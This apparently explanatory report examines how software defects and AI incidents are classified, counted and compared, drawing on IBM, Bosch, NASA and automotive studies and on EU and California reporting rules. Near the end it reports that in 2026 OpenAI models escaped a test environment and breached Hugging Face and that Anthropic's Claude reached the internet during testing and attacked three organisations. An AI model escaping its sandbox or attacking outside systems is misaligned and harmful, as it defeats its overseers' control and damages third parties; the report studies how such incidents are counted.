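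Even where the raters agreed perfectly, some of their choices were judgement calls. When a chatbot invented legal citations, both raters chose "safety and compliance" because of the legal consequences, but another careful user could choose "model drift" because the model had made something up.

The high kappas reported by Paul and Nandy and by Ranganathan and colleagues came after raters had reconciled their differences and, in the second study, revised their rulebook together. This is a good way to write clear rules, but new users don't have the benefit of the conversations in which the first raters worked out what the rules meant.

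People must also agree on what to classify. In *Agents of Chaos*, one coder identified 280 attack records and the other 251, but they had only 164 in common. Their kappa of 0.75 for the kind of attack was calculated from 159 of those shared records, so it doesn't cover attacks that only one coder noticed or that one coder split into two. For another field, what a safeguard was meant to protect or control, kappa was only 0.37. Two databases could use the same categories and still publish quite different totals.

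A more realistic test would use raters who had no part in designing the scheme and give them reports in the reporters' own words, including vague ones. The researchers would publish the agreement for each field, measured before anyone discussed the answers. Agreement would probably be lower than most published kappas, but the result would be more useful to a company deciding whether to adopt the scheme.

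### What errors do to trends and comparisons

Mistakes in individual labels matter less if they cancel out when someone counts hundreds of reports. They often don't. Suppose a rater gives the label "discarded instructions" to 80% of the flaws that deserve it and, by mistake, to 10% of the others. The share of flaws with the label is then:

observed share = 0.8 × true share + 0.1 × (1 − true share)

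If the true share is 20%, the observed share is 16% + 8% = 24%. If the true share rises to 30%, the observed share is 24% + 7% = 31%. The developer sees an increase of seven percentage points when the real increase was ten. The observed share still moves in the right direction, but normal variation in the data could easily hide a smaller real change.

Labels for rare categories are the most likely to be wrong. If only 2% of flaws deserve the label, the same rater will apply it to 11.4%, and about six in seven of those labels will be wrong. Low precision in a rare category, like the 13% that Lambros and Wilson found, can therefore result from a small error rate applied to the many incidents outside that category.

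A developer who knows the error rates can correct the observed share by subtracting 0.1 and dividing by 0.7, which turns 31% back into 30%. To estimate the rates, she needs a sample with trustworthy labels, and errors in those estimates carry over into the corrected share. If the rater actually gives the label to 12% of the other flaws instead of the estimated 10%, the true share is about 28%. Lambros and Wilson use a more elaborate correction of this kind and publish wide ranges for many categories as a result.

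Such a correction cannot recover a category that a classifier never uses. One classifier that Lambros and Wilson tested assigned a risk to every incident, although about 38% of the incidents in the human-labelled sample fit no risk on the list. Designers should check that a model uses values such as "unknown" and "out of scope" before they rely on its totals.

The correction also fails if the error rates change and nobody measures them again. Suppose the true share stays at 20%, but the developer switches to a new model that wrongly labels 5% of the other flaws instead of 10%. The observed share falls from 24% to 20%, and managers may mistake the drop for a real improvement. Relabelling some of last year's reports with the new model would reveal the mistake.

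Two companies with the same rate of a flaw can report different rates because their staff apply the label differently. Suppose 20% of the flaws at each company involve discarded instructions. Staff at the first company apply that label to 80% of the true cases and 10% of the others, so they record it for 24% of all flaws. Staff at the second company apply it to 60% of the true cases and 5% of the others, so they record it for 16%. The first company then appears to have the problem 50% more often.

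Two companies can both have high kappas and still classify reports differently, because colleagues who learned the same habits can agree with each other but not with people elsewhere. The companies would discover the difference only if staff from both labelled some of the same reports.

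## What happened when companies classified their defects

Consistent labels are useful only if they help someone make a better decision. To show that they do, a company would have to learn something new from its defects, act on it, and then check that the action helped. Published cases from IBM, Bosch, NASA and the car industry describe what people learned and sometimes what they changed, but they rarely include a check that the change helped.

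### Decisions that changed

*Improving software testing via ODC* (Butcher, Munro and Kratschmer, 2002) describes a very small IBM team that was about to release a product after inadequate testing. The team used ODC to recognise the risk, then postponed the release and added the missing test scenarios, which made the product more stable. More testing would presumably have helped whatever the reason for it, so ODC's contribution was the team's decision to postpone.

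The same paper describes two larger IBM projects. One team already had a mature, high-quality product and used ODC to choose specific testing strategies. Its goal was to reduce customer-reported defects and warranty costs, according to *Case Studies*, a page from Chillarege Inc., the consulting firm of ODC's inventor. The other team made middleware, software that connects other programs, and identified the areas of system test it needed to strengthen. The paper's abstract reports a better product only for the small team.

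A car project shows how classification can contradict expert opinion. For *Why Do We Not Learn from Defects?* (2013), Mellegård, Staron and Törner (the last of Volvo Car Corporation) interviewed automotive software developers, who repeatedly said that integration, the joining of separately built parts, was a major difficulty late in a project. One system's records seemed to confirm this, because defects surged shortly before a major software release.

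The defect reports were free text, so the researchers adapted the IEEE standard into a lighter scheme called LiDeC and applied it to a sample of the late defects. Testers had found most of these defects during integration testing, but most were logic errors (faulty computations or algorithms), and most corrections changed only a single unit. Such errors would normally already be present in the simulation models that engineers build first. People may have assumed that integration caused the defects found during it. Recording activity and type in separate fields helps to prevent this mistake.

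The evidence was mixed, because most corrections also required new system or functional tests, which suggests they affected other parts of the software. Mellegård and colleagues cautiously concluded that most late defects were not typical integration problems. The project had finished a year before they studied it, and they call the result a proof of concept. The result prompted discussion at the company, but they report no change in its software testing.

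Bosch changed its process. About 900 people developed software at its Gasoline Systems unit, which makes electronic controllers for engines. ODC's types mainly describe defects in code, but many of Bosch's defects were in function specifications, the documents that programmers work from. In *An Industrial Case Study of Implementing and Validating Defect Classification* (2005), Freimut, Denger and Ketterer therefore asked developers what they corrected in a specification when they fixed a defect, and based the types on their answers. They also dropped a planned category for defects introduced during concept development, because developers struggled to identify them.

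The person responsible for the new types checked them by reclassifying 68 defects that developers had already classified, which produced the kappa of 0.65. Freimut and colleagues then divided the specification reviews into two equal groups and compared the mix of defects in each. Bosch hadn't changed its process, so any difference between the groups would be normal variation. The shares of nine types differed by three percentage points or less, but the share of one other type differed by eight. If that type's share fell by eight points after a change in the reviews, the fall could easily be chance.

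Three types were especially common among specification defects that people found after code review, which meant that earlier reviews had missed them. Bosch's process experts agreed that reviewers should catch these defects sooner, and the company changed its specification reviews. The study ended before anyone could measure whether fewer defects escaped review. Freimut and colleagues kept the names of the three types confidential, so other companies could use only the method.

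### Anomalies on seven spacecraft

Many AI flaw reports concern systems already in use. The closest parallel in this literature comes from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where operators file a report whenever a system behaves unexpectedly, so the reports include near misses and misunderstandings as well as defects. In *Empirical Analysis of Safety-Critical Anomalies During Operations* (2004), Lutz and Mikulski classified 199 critical reports about seven spacecraft launched between 1989 and 1999. They used ODC's activity, trigger, target and type fields and adapted the values to space missions.

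The most common trigger, at 35%, was difficulty accessing or delivering data. Lutz and Mikulski knew that this caused many minor anomalies but had not expected it to trigger critical ones. About a third of the anomalies appeared in unusual situations, such as a hardware failure or recovery from an earlier fault. Only 18% occurred during critical phases such as launch or landing, so a team that concentrated on those phases would have missed most of the serious anomalies.

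Surprisingly, engineers most often responded by changing a procedure or document (61 anomalies), ahead of ground software (45) and flight software (44). In 41 cases they wrote or updated a procedure. In another 17, a suitable procedure already existed but people hadn't used it, usually because it hadn't reached the operators, so writing more procedures would do little to help.

When hardware failed, engineers changed the flight software more often than the hardware, since they couldn't reach the spacecraft to make repairs. The location of the fix was therefore poor evidence of where the fault was.

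In 27 cases (14%), nobody fixed anything. Only five of these involved spacecraft that NASA had lost before anyone could make a correction, the explanation Lutz and Mikulski first suspected. In eight others, the software had worked correctly but the operator had expected something else. A scheme that accepted only confirmed defects would have discarded these eight, although they show where training or documentation needs to improve.

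Some anomalies broke ODC's rule that exactly one value should fit each field. A critical anomaly might require two failures at once, and recording only the later one would hide how the two were connected. An anomaly could also have two corrections. In one case, operators followed a new procedure to avoid the dangerous situation until engineers added software to handle it.

Lutz and Mikulski suggest that future missions use a checklist of situations that required new procedures on earlier missions. This is a sensible use of the data, but they didn't follow a later mission to see whether it had fewer anomalies. They also chose spacecraft whose projects kept the most consistent records, so other projects might find the method harder to apply.

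### Did the changes work?

Some accounts report measured improvements. *ODC* (Chillarege, 2006) gives figures for IBM and the telecommunications company Nortel. *A Literature Review of Research in Software Defect Reporting* (Strate and Laplante, 2013) summarises a study that examined nine companies' defect tracking systems and then changed what data was collected.

| Where | What people did | Reported result |
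|---|---|---|
| A large IBM product | Used ODC for several years, after about two years of other quality work | Defects fell from about 1,500 to 20 per million lines of code over the whole period; savings of about $100 million |
| Nortel | Used ODC to find root causes and direct development for about five years | Savings of more than $250 million |
| The study of nine companies' systems | Changed which data to collect about defects | Faulty fixes caused 8% of post-release defects, down from 33% |

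IBM's improvement is very large, and ODC may well explain part of it. Earlier methods had reduced defects about fourfold before progress stalled, and a further reduction of roughly fifteenfold came while IBM was using ODC. But Chillarege doesn't compare the product with a similar one that went without ODC. He also says that the IBM and Nortel programmes included analysis methods, organisational models and a system for getting results to managers, so classification was only part of what changed.

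Companies may also start such programmes when things are going unusually badly. Nortel was dealing with what Chillarege calls "a difficult development situation", so its results might have improved somewhat anyway. Chillarege invented ODC and owns a firm that sells training in it, so he knows these programmes well but also has a reason to present them favourably.

The drop in faulty fixes is more specific and therefore easier to interpret. Programmers probably made fewer of them, because if the number had stayed the same, other defects would have had to increase more than fivefold to bring the share of faulty fixes down to 8%. The new data may have helped programmers, though they may also have taken more care because researchers were studying their work.

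The underlying study is apparently *Enhancing Defect Tracking Systems to Facilitate Software Quality Improvement* (Li, Stålhane and colleagues, 2012). It recommends simple changes to a company's existing defect data, each aimed at a particular goal. According to Mellegård and colleagues, it draws on experience applying classification in two organisations. If so, the best evidence of improvement comes from modest changes to existing records, which a company can make without adopting all of ODC.

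The Bosch, car and spacecraft studies had no control groups. The people who report on a scheme often designed it, as at Bosch and in the car project. A team that abandons classification after six months has little reason to write a paper. Some apparent successes are also unpublished, such as the case studies that Chillarege Inc. uses in its training. A company with several similar teams could get better evidence by introducing classification in half of them and comparing the defects that customers later report.

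Old defect records can be unreliable, so classifying defects from text alone is risky. *The Secret Life of Bugs* (Wilson, 2021) reviews a study of ten randomly selected bugs at Microsoft. The researchers compared the electronic records with what 26 people told them in interviews and found the records deeply unreliable, though ten bugs are too few to estimate an error rate for the industry. Lutz and Mikulski reduced the risk of misclassifying defects by asking project staff about unclear reports.

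### Is ODC ten times faster than root cause analysis?

Chillarege claims that ODC cuts the time needed for root cause analysis tenfold. He estimates that an expert typically takes about an hour to investigate one defect in detail, while someone with eight hours of ODC training can classify one in less than four minutes. For a product with 1,000 defects, that is about 1,000 hours of investigation or 67 hours of classification, a ratio of fifteen to one.

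But those 67 hours cover only the labeling. An analyst still has to look for patterns in the labels, and the team has to work out what the patterns mean and what to do about them. For the whole process to be ten times faster, this remaining work could take no more than 33 hours. That may be possible with clean data and an experienced analyst, but Chillarege gives no figure for it. He also suggests investigating smaller groups of defects in the traditional way. Doing so for 50 defects would take about 50 hours, which is already more than the 33 available.

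The estimate for classification itself is believable. In the spacecraft study, two analysts each spent one to three minutes classifying a report and another one to three comparing answers. Their combined time was 4 to 12 minutes per report, plus about five minutes of joint discussion for the few on which they still disagreed. Much of that time went to a second opinion, which a company might not need for every defect.

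A company could instead spend the same 67 hours on traditional root cause analysis, which Chillarege notes usually covers only a sample of defects. That is enough time for about 67 investigations, which might reveal why nobody wrote down a requirement. An ODC label can't reveal that, but labels for all 1,000 defects might show an unusual cluster in one component that a small sample would miss. No one appears to have used both methods on the same defects for the same number of hours, then compared the decisions that followed.

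The tenfold claim is therefore reasonable for the time spent going through a large set of defects, but unproven for the time spent finding their causes. Chillarege Inc. also advertises that ODC makes root cause analysis "100x better", which is harder to test because "better" has no obvious unit.

### How many companies use these schemes?

Few companies seem to use a full scheme. Wagner wrote in 2008 that companies often classified only a defect's impact or severity. This helps a project manager decide what to correct first, but it can't show which tests let the defects through. Chillarege and Ram Prasad had written in 2002 that few organisations had the resources and skills to look back at a project using quantitative methods.

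To find evidence of adoption, Mellegård and colleagues searched the IEEE's online library in October 2012 for work on software defect classification. They found 70 publications from 1986 to 2012. Several evaluated a scheme inside a company, including the Bosch study and IBM's three cases, but none examined how widely companies had adopted such schemes or what companies would need from one. *Improving Defect Management in Automotive Software Development*, a thesis about LiDeC, likewise found little research on how efficiently companies could apply such schemes or how reliable the resulting data was.

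This is weak evidence about adoption, since companies can classify defects for years without publishing anything. The researchers also searched only one library and sorted the publications by title and abstract. Their results do show that researchers had spent decades proposing and refining schemes without finding out who used them.

There is little evidence from after 2013. *Quality improvement through Orthogonal Root Cause* describes the classification of 200 defects in a company's healthcare claims software, all reported and fixed over six months in 2020 and 2021. The fields included origin, trigger, type and the kind of fix, with trigger values written for the company's own products, such as integration with another company's software. The people who ran the study collected and analysed the data by hand. The study shows that ODC's ideas were still in use almost thirty years after IBM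 published them, but six months of data don't show that the company classified defects routinely.

Mellegård and colleagues called for a survey of how many companies classify their defects and what they do with the results. No one seems to have published one, so it's unclear whether the practice has become more or less common since 2013.

### Why classification did not spread

One explanation is that general categories don't fit a company's own work. Wagner cites several case studies in which people found general defect types hard to use and had to adapt them. Bosch's experience supports this, and its developers said they preferred to help design the scheme rather than have one imposed on them. But adapting a scheme takes time, and a company may never start if nobody there knows both its products and defect measurement.

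Too much detail is another likely reason. Mellegård and colleagues point out that the IEEE standard lists 80 values for type alone. They argue that this makes extra work both for developers, who have to choose among the values, and for analysts, who have to combine them into something useful. LiDeC arranges its values in levels, so a company can add detail where it needs it and still compare broader groups.

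A long form can reduce the number of defects people report. TechTarget's *Defect tracking* describes a company whose tracking tool required data that nobody analysed. Someone had wrongly believed that CMMI, a widely used model for judging how well an organisation develops software, called for it. Entering data took so much work that people avoided reporting real defects. After the company removed much of the required data, people used the system more consistently. This is one practitioner's account, but the explanation is plausible.

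The nine companies that Strate and Laplante discuss also found that most of the data they collected did little to improve their defect reports. The person who fills in a form often doesn't benefit from the extra fields. In *Survey Reproduction of Defect Reporting in Industrial Software Development*, Mäntylä reports what information about a defect 74 professional developers considered most important. Their answers included the steps to reproduce it, the observed behaviour, screenshots and the affected part of the application. All of these help someone repair the defect, while a classification mainly helps whoever plans the next project, so developers have less reason to classify defects carefully.

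Careless answers then make the results less useful, which gives people even less reason to take care. *Monitoring and Improving the Quality of ODC Data*, by Saraiya, Lohner and Baik at Motorola, reports that poor data led to wrong analysis, which made it harder to establish ODC in a large organisation. The paper proposes the "Harmony Matrix" technique to improve data collection.

People may also abandon a practice that gets good results. Around 1991 IBM's management told its developers to practise causal analysis of individual defects. Chillarege recalls that the practice had almost vanished little more than a year later, although IBM had established that it paid for itself. He blames fatigue as well as cost, and presents ODC as the remedy because it takes less effort from each engineer. ODC still depends on engineers answering the questions year after year, so fatigue could slowly affect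 it too.

Mellegård and colleagues put most weight on a different explanation, that the people who control budgets don't get the results in a form they can use. ODC and the IEEE standard describe technical details that matter to developers. A product manager who hears that most late defects are logic errors doesn't learn whether to pay for more unit testing, how much it would cost, or which later repairs it might avoid. The schemes offer little guidance on how to work that out.

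This explanation fits the cases in which people acted. At Bosch, the researchers first used existing data and interviews to give managers a rough estimate of where defects arose and where people found them. Managers could see what a more detailed classification might add before they paid for it, and Freimut and colleagues say this made the managers easy to convince. *Building an Effective Software Issues Scorecard* describes work at Volvo Car Group by Rana, Lagercrantz and Staron to present data about software problems in a way that would help people at different levels of the company make decisions.

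## Comparing reports from different developers

Bosch and NASA each studied records from one organisation, whose staff had collected them under much the same rules. Reports about different AI developers are seldom collected so consistently. In autumn 2026 the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). That summer, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while Anthropic's Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Each company had one incident if a whole episode counts as one, but Anthropic had three if each victim counts separately.

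Two developers' counts are comparable only if they use the same unit, the same rules for accepting reports, and the same category definitions. Comparing them also requires knowing how much people used each system. The unit comes first, because calculating a rate requires knowing what to count.

### When an incident begins and ends

The editors of the AI Incident Database have struggled for years to decide what counts as one incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, or when the incident ended, since many children went into foster care and the harm to their families continued. An editor could reasonably record the scandal as one incident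 or as a separate incident for every family.

The database divides events inconsistently. It treats some long-running Russian disinformation campaigns as single incidents, but a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, has its own entry because there was enough reporting about it. One entry covers a US investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, while a single pile-up in a tunnel has its own. Counts of entries by manufacturer therefore partly reflect how journalists divided events into stories.

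Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether a failure that recurs should count once or many times. They also point out that the European Commission's reporting template has separate dates for an incident's start, end and detection but doesn't define them. The "end" could be the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped, and those days may be years apart.

The hospital case suggests counting reports, flaws and incidents separately. The nurse filed one report about one flaw, but if the developer's estimate is right, there were about 114 incidents. A comparison of two developers should count flaws to measure how much repair work they face and incidents to measure the danger to patients. The number of reports is mainly useful for deciding how many people are needed to read them.

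This doesn't settle harder cases, such as a recommendation algorithm that spreads election lies. It may damage public debate without measurably harming any one viewer, so there are no individual incidents to add up. It seems best to record such a case once, keep it out of rates based on individual harms, and give the date of the first known harm. Sidhu and colleagues mention the option of marking each date as known, estimated or unknown, which would at least keep readers from mistaking an estimate for a known date.

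### One flaw in several models

The editors of the AI Incident Database proposed the term "incident variant" for a repeated failure that has the same causes as a known incident, produces similar harm and involves the same AI system. If the hospital's assistant gave two patients wrong doses, the term would apply once somebody had established the cause. It wouldn't cover the same failure in two developers' models, because those are different systems.

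Longpre and colleagues found that recipients of flaw reports don't share them by default. If a researcher finds a text that makes models from four developers ignore their restrictions, she therefore has to tell all four herself. It isn't obvious how many flaws the four resulting reports describe.

If one correction would fix all four products, such as a patch to a faulty inference engine they all run, the four reports can be counted as one flaw. If each developer has to retrain its own model, there are four flaws with the same trigger. In both cases the reports should share an identifier, so that a reader can count either the attack or the affected systems. The CVE programme does something similar for ordinary software, using public identifiers so that people know they are discussing the same vulnerability.

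Somebody also has to check that the link is real. The best evidence comes from running the same text on each model several times and recording the settings. Similar complaints only suggest a link, as the two hospital assistants showed. A link should start as "suspected" and become "confirmed" if such a test supports it. Without any links, a researcher who reports a shared flaw only to the one developer that pays for findings would make the other three look safer than they are.

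### More reports and a lower rate

The figures below are invented. Two developers each offer a health assistant, and someone wants to know which one gives more wrong doses.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of wrong doses in a year | 900 | 300 |
| Incidents, after merging reports of the same event | 600 | 240 |
| Incidents that both developers' rules would accept | 360 | 240 |
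| Incidents that fit a shared definition of "wrong dose" | 300 | 240 |
| Conversations about doses | 6 million | 1.2 million |
| Reported incidents per million conversations | 50 | 200 |

Developer A starts with three times as many reports as Developer B. Merging reports of the same event removes 300 of A's. B doesn't accept reports of near misses, so the comparison has to exclude A's, which removes another 240. A also files advice to take a drug at the wrong time of day under "wrong dose", and B doesn't. After adjusting for these differences, A still has more incidents than B, but people use its assistant five times as much, so its incident rate is a quarter of B's.

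The choice of denominator can reverse the result again. Suppose all the errors happened in long conversations, of which A had 300,000 and B had 600,000. Then A's assistant failed in 1 in 1,000 long conversations and B's in 1 in 2,500. A's assistant is worse in long conversations, though its customers seldom have them. A hospital that expects long conversations should choose B. The number of users or conversations is a reasonable denominator when nobody knows the trigger, but once the trigger is known, the best denominator is the number of times it occurred.

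Both rates also leave out every incident that nobody reported:

reported rate = actual rate × share of incidents reported

If A's customers report 1 wrong dose in 20 and B's report 1 in 5, the actual rate of wrong doses is 1,000 per million conversations for both. The developers would have to estimate those shares, for example by having pharmacists check a random sample of each developer's conversations. They could then compare the error rates in the two samples and ignore the reports.

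Very serious incidents are so rare that chance alone can produce a large difference between developers' counts. If two developers have equal use and equal risk, and four independent incidents occur, one developer will have at least three about five times in eight. Incidents from a single episode, such as one model's attacks on several organisations, aren't independent, so they are even weaker evidence of a difference in risk.

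### More searching finds more flaws

Counts of software vulnerabilities can depend strongly on how hard people look for them. By mid-November 2026, people had recorded more than 100,000 that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. AI-written code may have added some new flaws, but software can hardly have become twice as faulty in a year, so most of the increase presumably reflects better searching.

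The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4% while the total number of vulnerabilities doubled, so the number exploited roughly doubled too. A company deciding how fast to patch needs that number as well as the percentage.

AI developers differ at least as much in how hard they look. Suppose developer A runs 100,000 test conversations and finds 60 distinct flaws, while B runs 5,000 and finds 15. The raw counts make A look worse. Dividing flaws by conversations makes B look five times worse, which is also unfair, because the first tests usually find the easy flaws and later ones find fewer. It is better to compare the developers at the same effort. If A had found 18 flaws after its first 5,000 conversations, the fair comparison is 18 with 15, and there is little to choose between them. (The tests would have to be similar, since 5,000 attacks and 5,000 ordinary questions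 reveal different flaws.)

Developers also notice incidents in different ways once a product is in use. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A company that adds a good monitor, or puts a "report" button where users can see it, will record more incidents even if its product hasn't changed. If customers or regulators punish it for the higher number, it has a reason to remove the button.

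### Three ways to combine records

The simplest solution is for everyone to use one form. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's version. Ten of its 29 criteria appeared in at least three of the four existing frameworks they examined, and they added the other 19 to cover important details. They want countries to agree on a form before setting up their own reporting schemes, because aligning the schemes afterwards would cost more.

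The framework makes only seven criteria mandatory: the title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity and the type of harm. The date and the system's name, version and developer are optional. Two countries could follow the framework and still be unable to say how many incidents involved each developer. Perset and colleagues allow a country to make more criteria mandatory, but that helps only with reports from that country.

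The form makes types of harm easier to compare because everyone chooses from the same list. It helps less with comparing rates of harm, because its closest measure of use is an optional field for breadth of deployment, which ranges from a pilot project to widespread use across sectors or countries. An assistant with two million users and one with a billion could both count as widespread.

The AI Incident Database instead applies several taxonomies to one collection of incidents. Analysts can add a new taxonomy without asking anyone to report again, and readers can see where two classifications of an incident differ. The weakness is incomplete coverage. When the editors wrote their paper, analysts had classified only 214 of the more than 750 incidents under CSET's harm taxonomy and 188 under the GMF failure taxonomy. If they had picked incidents independently and at random, only about 54 would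 have been classified under both, too few to study how each kind of failure relates to each kind of harm.

The incidents classified with GMF weren't chosen at random. GMF describes technical failures, so it is of little use for a convincing deepfake, where the technology did what its user wanted. Even classifying every incident wouldn't supply facts that never became public.

### What a crosswalk loses

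The third approach is a crosswalk, a table that translates one scheme's values into another's. Organisations can keep their own forms, so this is probably the easiest approach to get them to accept. It works well when two schemes use different names for the same thing, but the same name can also have two meanings, as "incident" does.

| What happened | AI Incident Database | OECD | Invented number of records |
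|---|---|---|---|
| A patient took a wrong dose and fell ill | Incident | Incident | 20 |
| A nurse caught a wrong dose in time | Incident | Hazard | 100 |
| A tester found that the assistant could lose its dosing instructions | Issue | Hazard | 30 |

The database's editors plan to harmonise their "issues" with the OECD's "hazards". A crosswalk that matched "incident" with "incident" and "issue" with "hazard" would classify the database's 150 records as 120 incidents and 30 hazards, but the OECD's own rules would classify them as 20 incidents and 130 hazards. Comparing a developer in one collection with a developer in the other could therefore show a sixfold difference in incident counts caused entirely by the crosswalk.

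A more careful crosswalk would map the database's "incident" to "incident or hazard". This is accurate, but someone would have to reread 120 records to classify them as one or the other. Splitting them by a fixed ratio, such as one harmful event for every five near misses, assumes that all developers have the same mix, which is one of the things the comparison is meant to test.

A hierarchy avoids most of this loss. The database could divide the value "incident" into "harm occurred" and "near miss". It could then publish its own total of 120, and anyone who wanted the OECD's total could count only the 20 harmful events and move the near misses to the hazards. This is already possible for the incidents that CSET's analysts have classified, because CSET's taxonomy separates harm events, near misses and issues.

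A hierarchy helps only if people record the narrow values at the start. The OECD's list of ways in which an AI system can be linked to an incident has a single value for "overreliance and intentional misuse". It would cover both a nurse who trusts a wrong dose from an AI system and a criminal who uses a chatbot to write scam messages. MIT's causal taxonomy separates intentional from unintentional outcomes, so a crosswalk can't map the OECD's value to either category on the basis of that value alone. Some reporters will have explained which they meant in the text box beside it, but for the other reports that information is lost.

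### When the definitions change

A developer that changes its own definitions has the same problem when it compares one year with the next. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm, and less than 1% did major harm. If that hospital had counted only harmful incidents, it would have recorded about 180 of every 1,000. If it had then started to count incidents that did no harm, its total would have risen more than fivefold without any change in the care it gave.

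New technology makes some changes to a taxonomy unavoidable. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a taxonomy based on technical methods that predates the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and would now put most incidents under "other". Revising it would make the labels informative again, but the new categories would all appear to grow from zero because the older cases would still be labelled "other".

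One remedy is for staff to classify each report under both the old and new rules for a while. If they count 90 incidents under the old rules and 450 under the new ones over three months, they can divide later totals by five to roughly continue the old series. That ratio may not last, since people who learn that a developer wants near misses will report more of them. A safer method is to keep the original text of every report, store the version of the scheme with each label, and relabel a sample of old reports under the new rules.

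### What developers hold back

Comparing reports from different developers requires facts that only the developers have, such as how many conversations took place, how much testing they did and what they changed after an incident. Usage figures are valuable to competitors. According to Wei and Heim's review of nine safety-critical industries, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, AI developers have also been reluctant to share information about their models and training data. People in other industries often say they don't report because they fear liability or are unsure how a report would be treated legally. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. Some firms write less down because of that fear, which leaves their own investigators with less evidence too.

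Developers have better reasons for withholding some details. Publishing a working attack before anyone has fixed the flaw could help criminals. Conversation logs contain personal information. Sidhu and colleagues say people can sometimes recover it even after a company has disguised or aggregated the data.

Aviation's solution was to give the reports to an organisation that can't punish anyone. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, removes identifying details and, with certain exceptions, keeps the reports out of the regulator's enforcement actions. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, and some contained information that no other source had.

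NASA also runs a confidential system of the same design for reporting near misses on US railroads, but only 23 of about 800 companies took part, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. A trusted operator therefore isn't enough to make such a system work. Aviation's regulator had involved the industry early and runs some of its other reporting programmes with labour unions, which hardly exist in AI. AI developers also compete fiercely, and their products cause harm in many different industries. An AI scheme that relied on voluntary participation might fare more like the railway system than the aviation one.

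The approach that succeeded in aviation can also make companies harder to compare. Removing details that could identify a reporter may mean removing the company's name, and without it, nobody can tell which company has the higher rate. The review found that few systems both help an industry learn and hold companies responsible, because the two goals need opposite designs. A voluntary AI scheme may be able to show that long conversations are a common trigger across the industry, but ranking developers would probably require a legal duty to report.

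### What developers must report now

Legal duties produce comparable data only if companies can't easily avoid them. US car manufacturers facing unclear rules about safety defects denied that defects existed or that they affected safety. One later recalled its cars over the same problems the regulator had identified. Some US states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, so companies didn't report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this gap. Overlapping duties also make data hard to combine, as in the US, where 22 federal agencies have at least 45 separate requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents.

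The EU AI Act's deadlines of two, ten and fifteen days cover high-risk AI systems. An amendment has postponed the rules for those systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 when the AI is part of a regulated product, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The deadlines should therefore have little practical effect until the rules apply.

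The developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" and say what they have done in response, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* ("OpenAI did not report a security incident"). The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026. Euractiv notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before developers must report it.

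The EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contains the clearest duty to report causes. Developers who sign it agree to include a root cause analysis in their reports of serious incidents, including the factors that led the model to produce the harmful output. Sidhu and colleagues explain that developers using the Commission's reporting template can give a likely cause at first and the definitive root cause in the final report.

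California's SB 53 gives a developer of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law requires the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, but it doesn't require a root cause. New York has since adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident, so reports to the two states should at least describe the same kind of event.

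OpenAI's reports in 2026 show how much official counts can depend on a company's reading of the rules. According to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), the company filed a serious incident report that the AI Act may not have required. It filed no formal report about another security incident, known as "RubyGems", though Euractiv found that the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. If another developer has no reports on file, it may have had no incidents, or it may have decided that its incidents didn't qualify.

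It is also unclear whether the Act, which exempts research, covers models that escape during testing, a question discussed in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Stanciuc reported that people familiar with the Commission's thinking had told Bloomberg the summer's breaches could still count as a failure to assess risks, but legal experts have doubted this. The AI Office found the documents both companies had volunteered insufficient and asked for more information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). On 6 December the Commission was still assessing their replies, and it could open formal investigations that month or in January.

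Uuk's questions cover the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the changes that followed, but not how much testing each company had done. For models that escape from tests, the nearest equivalent of usage is the number of test runs in which a model had some way to reach the internet. If one company had ten thousand such runs and the other had a million, the same number of escapes would mean a rate a hundred times higher at the first company.
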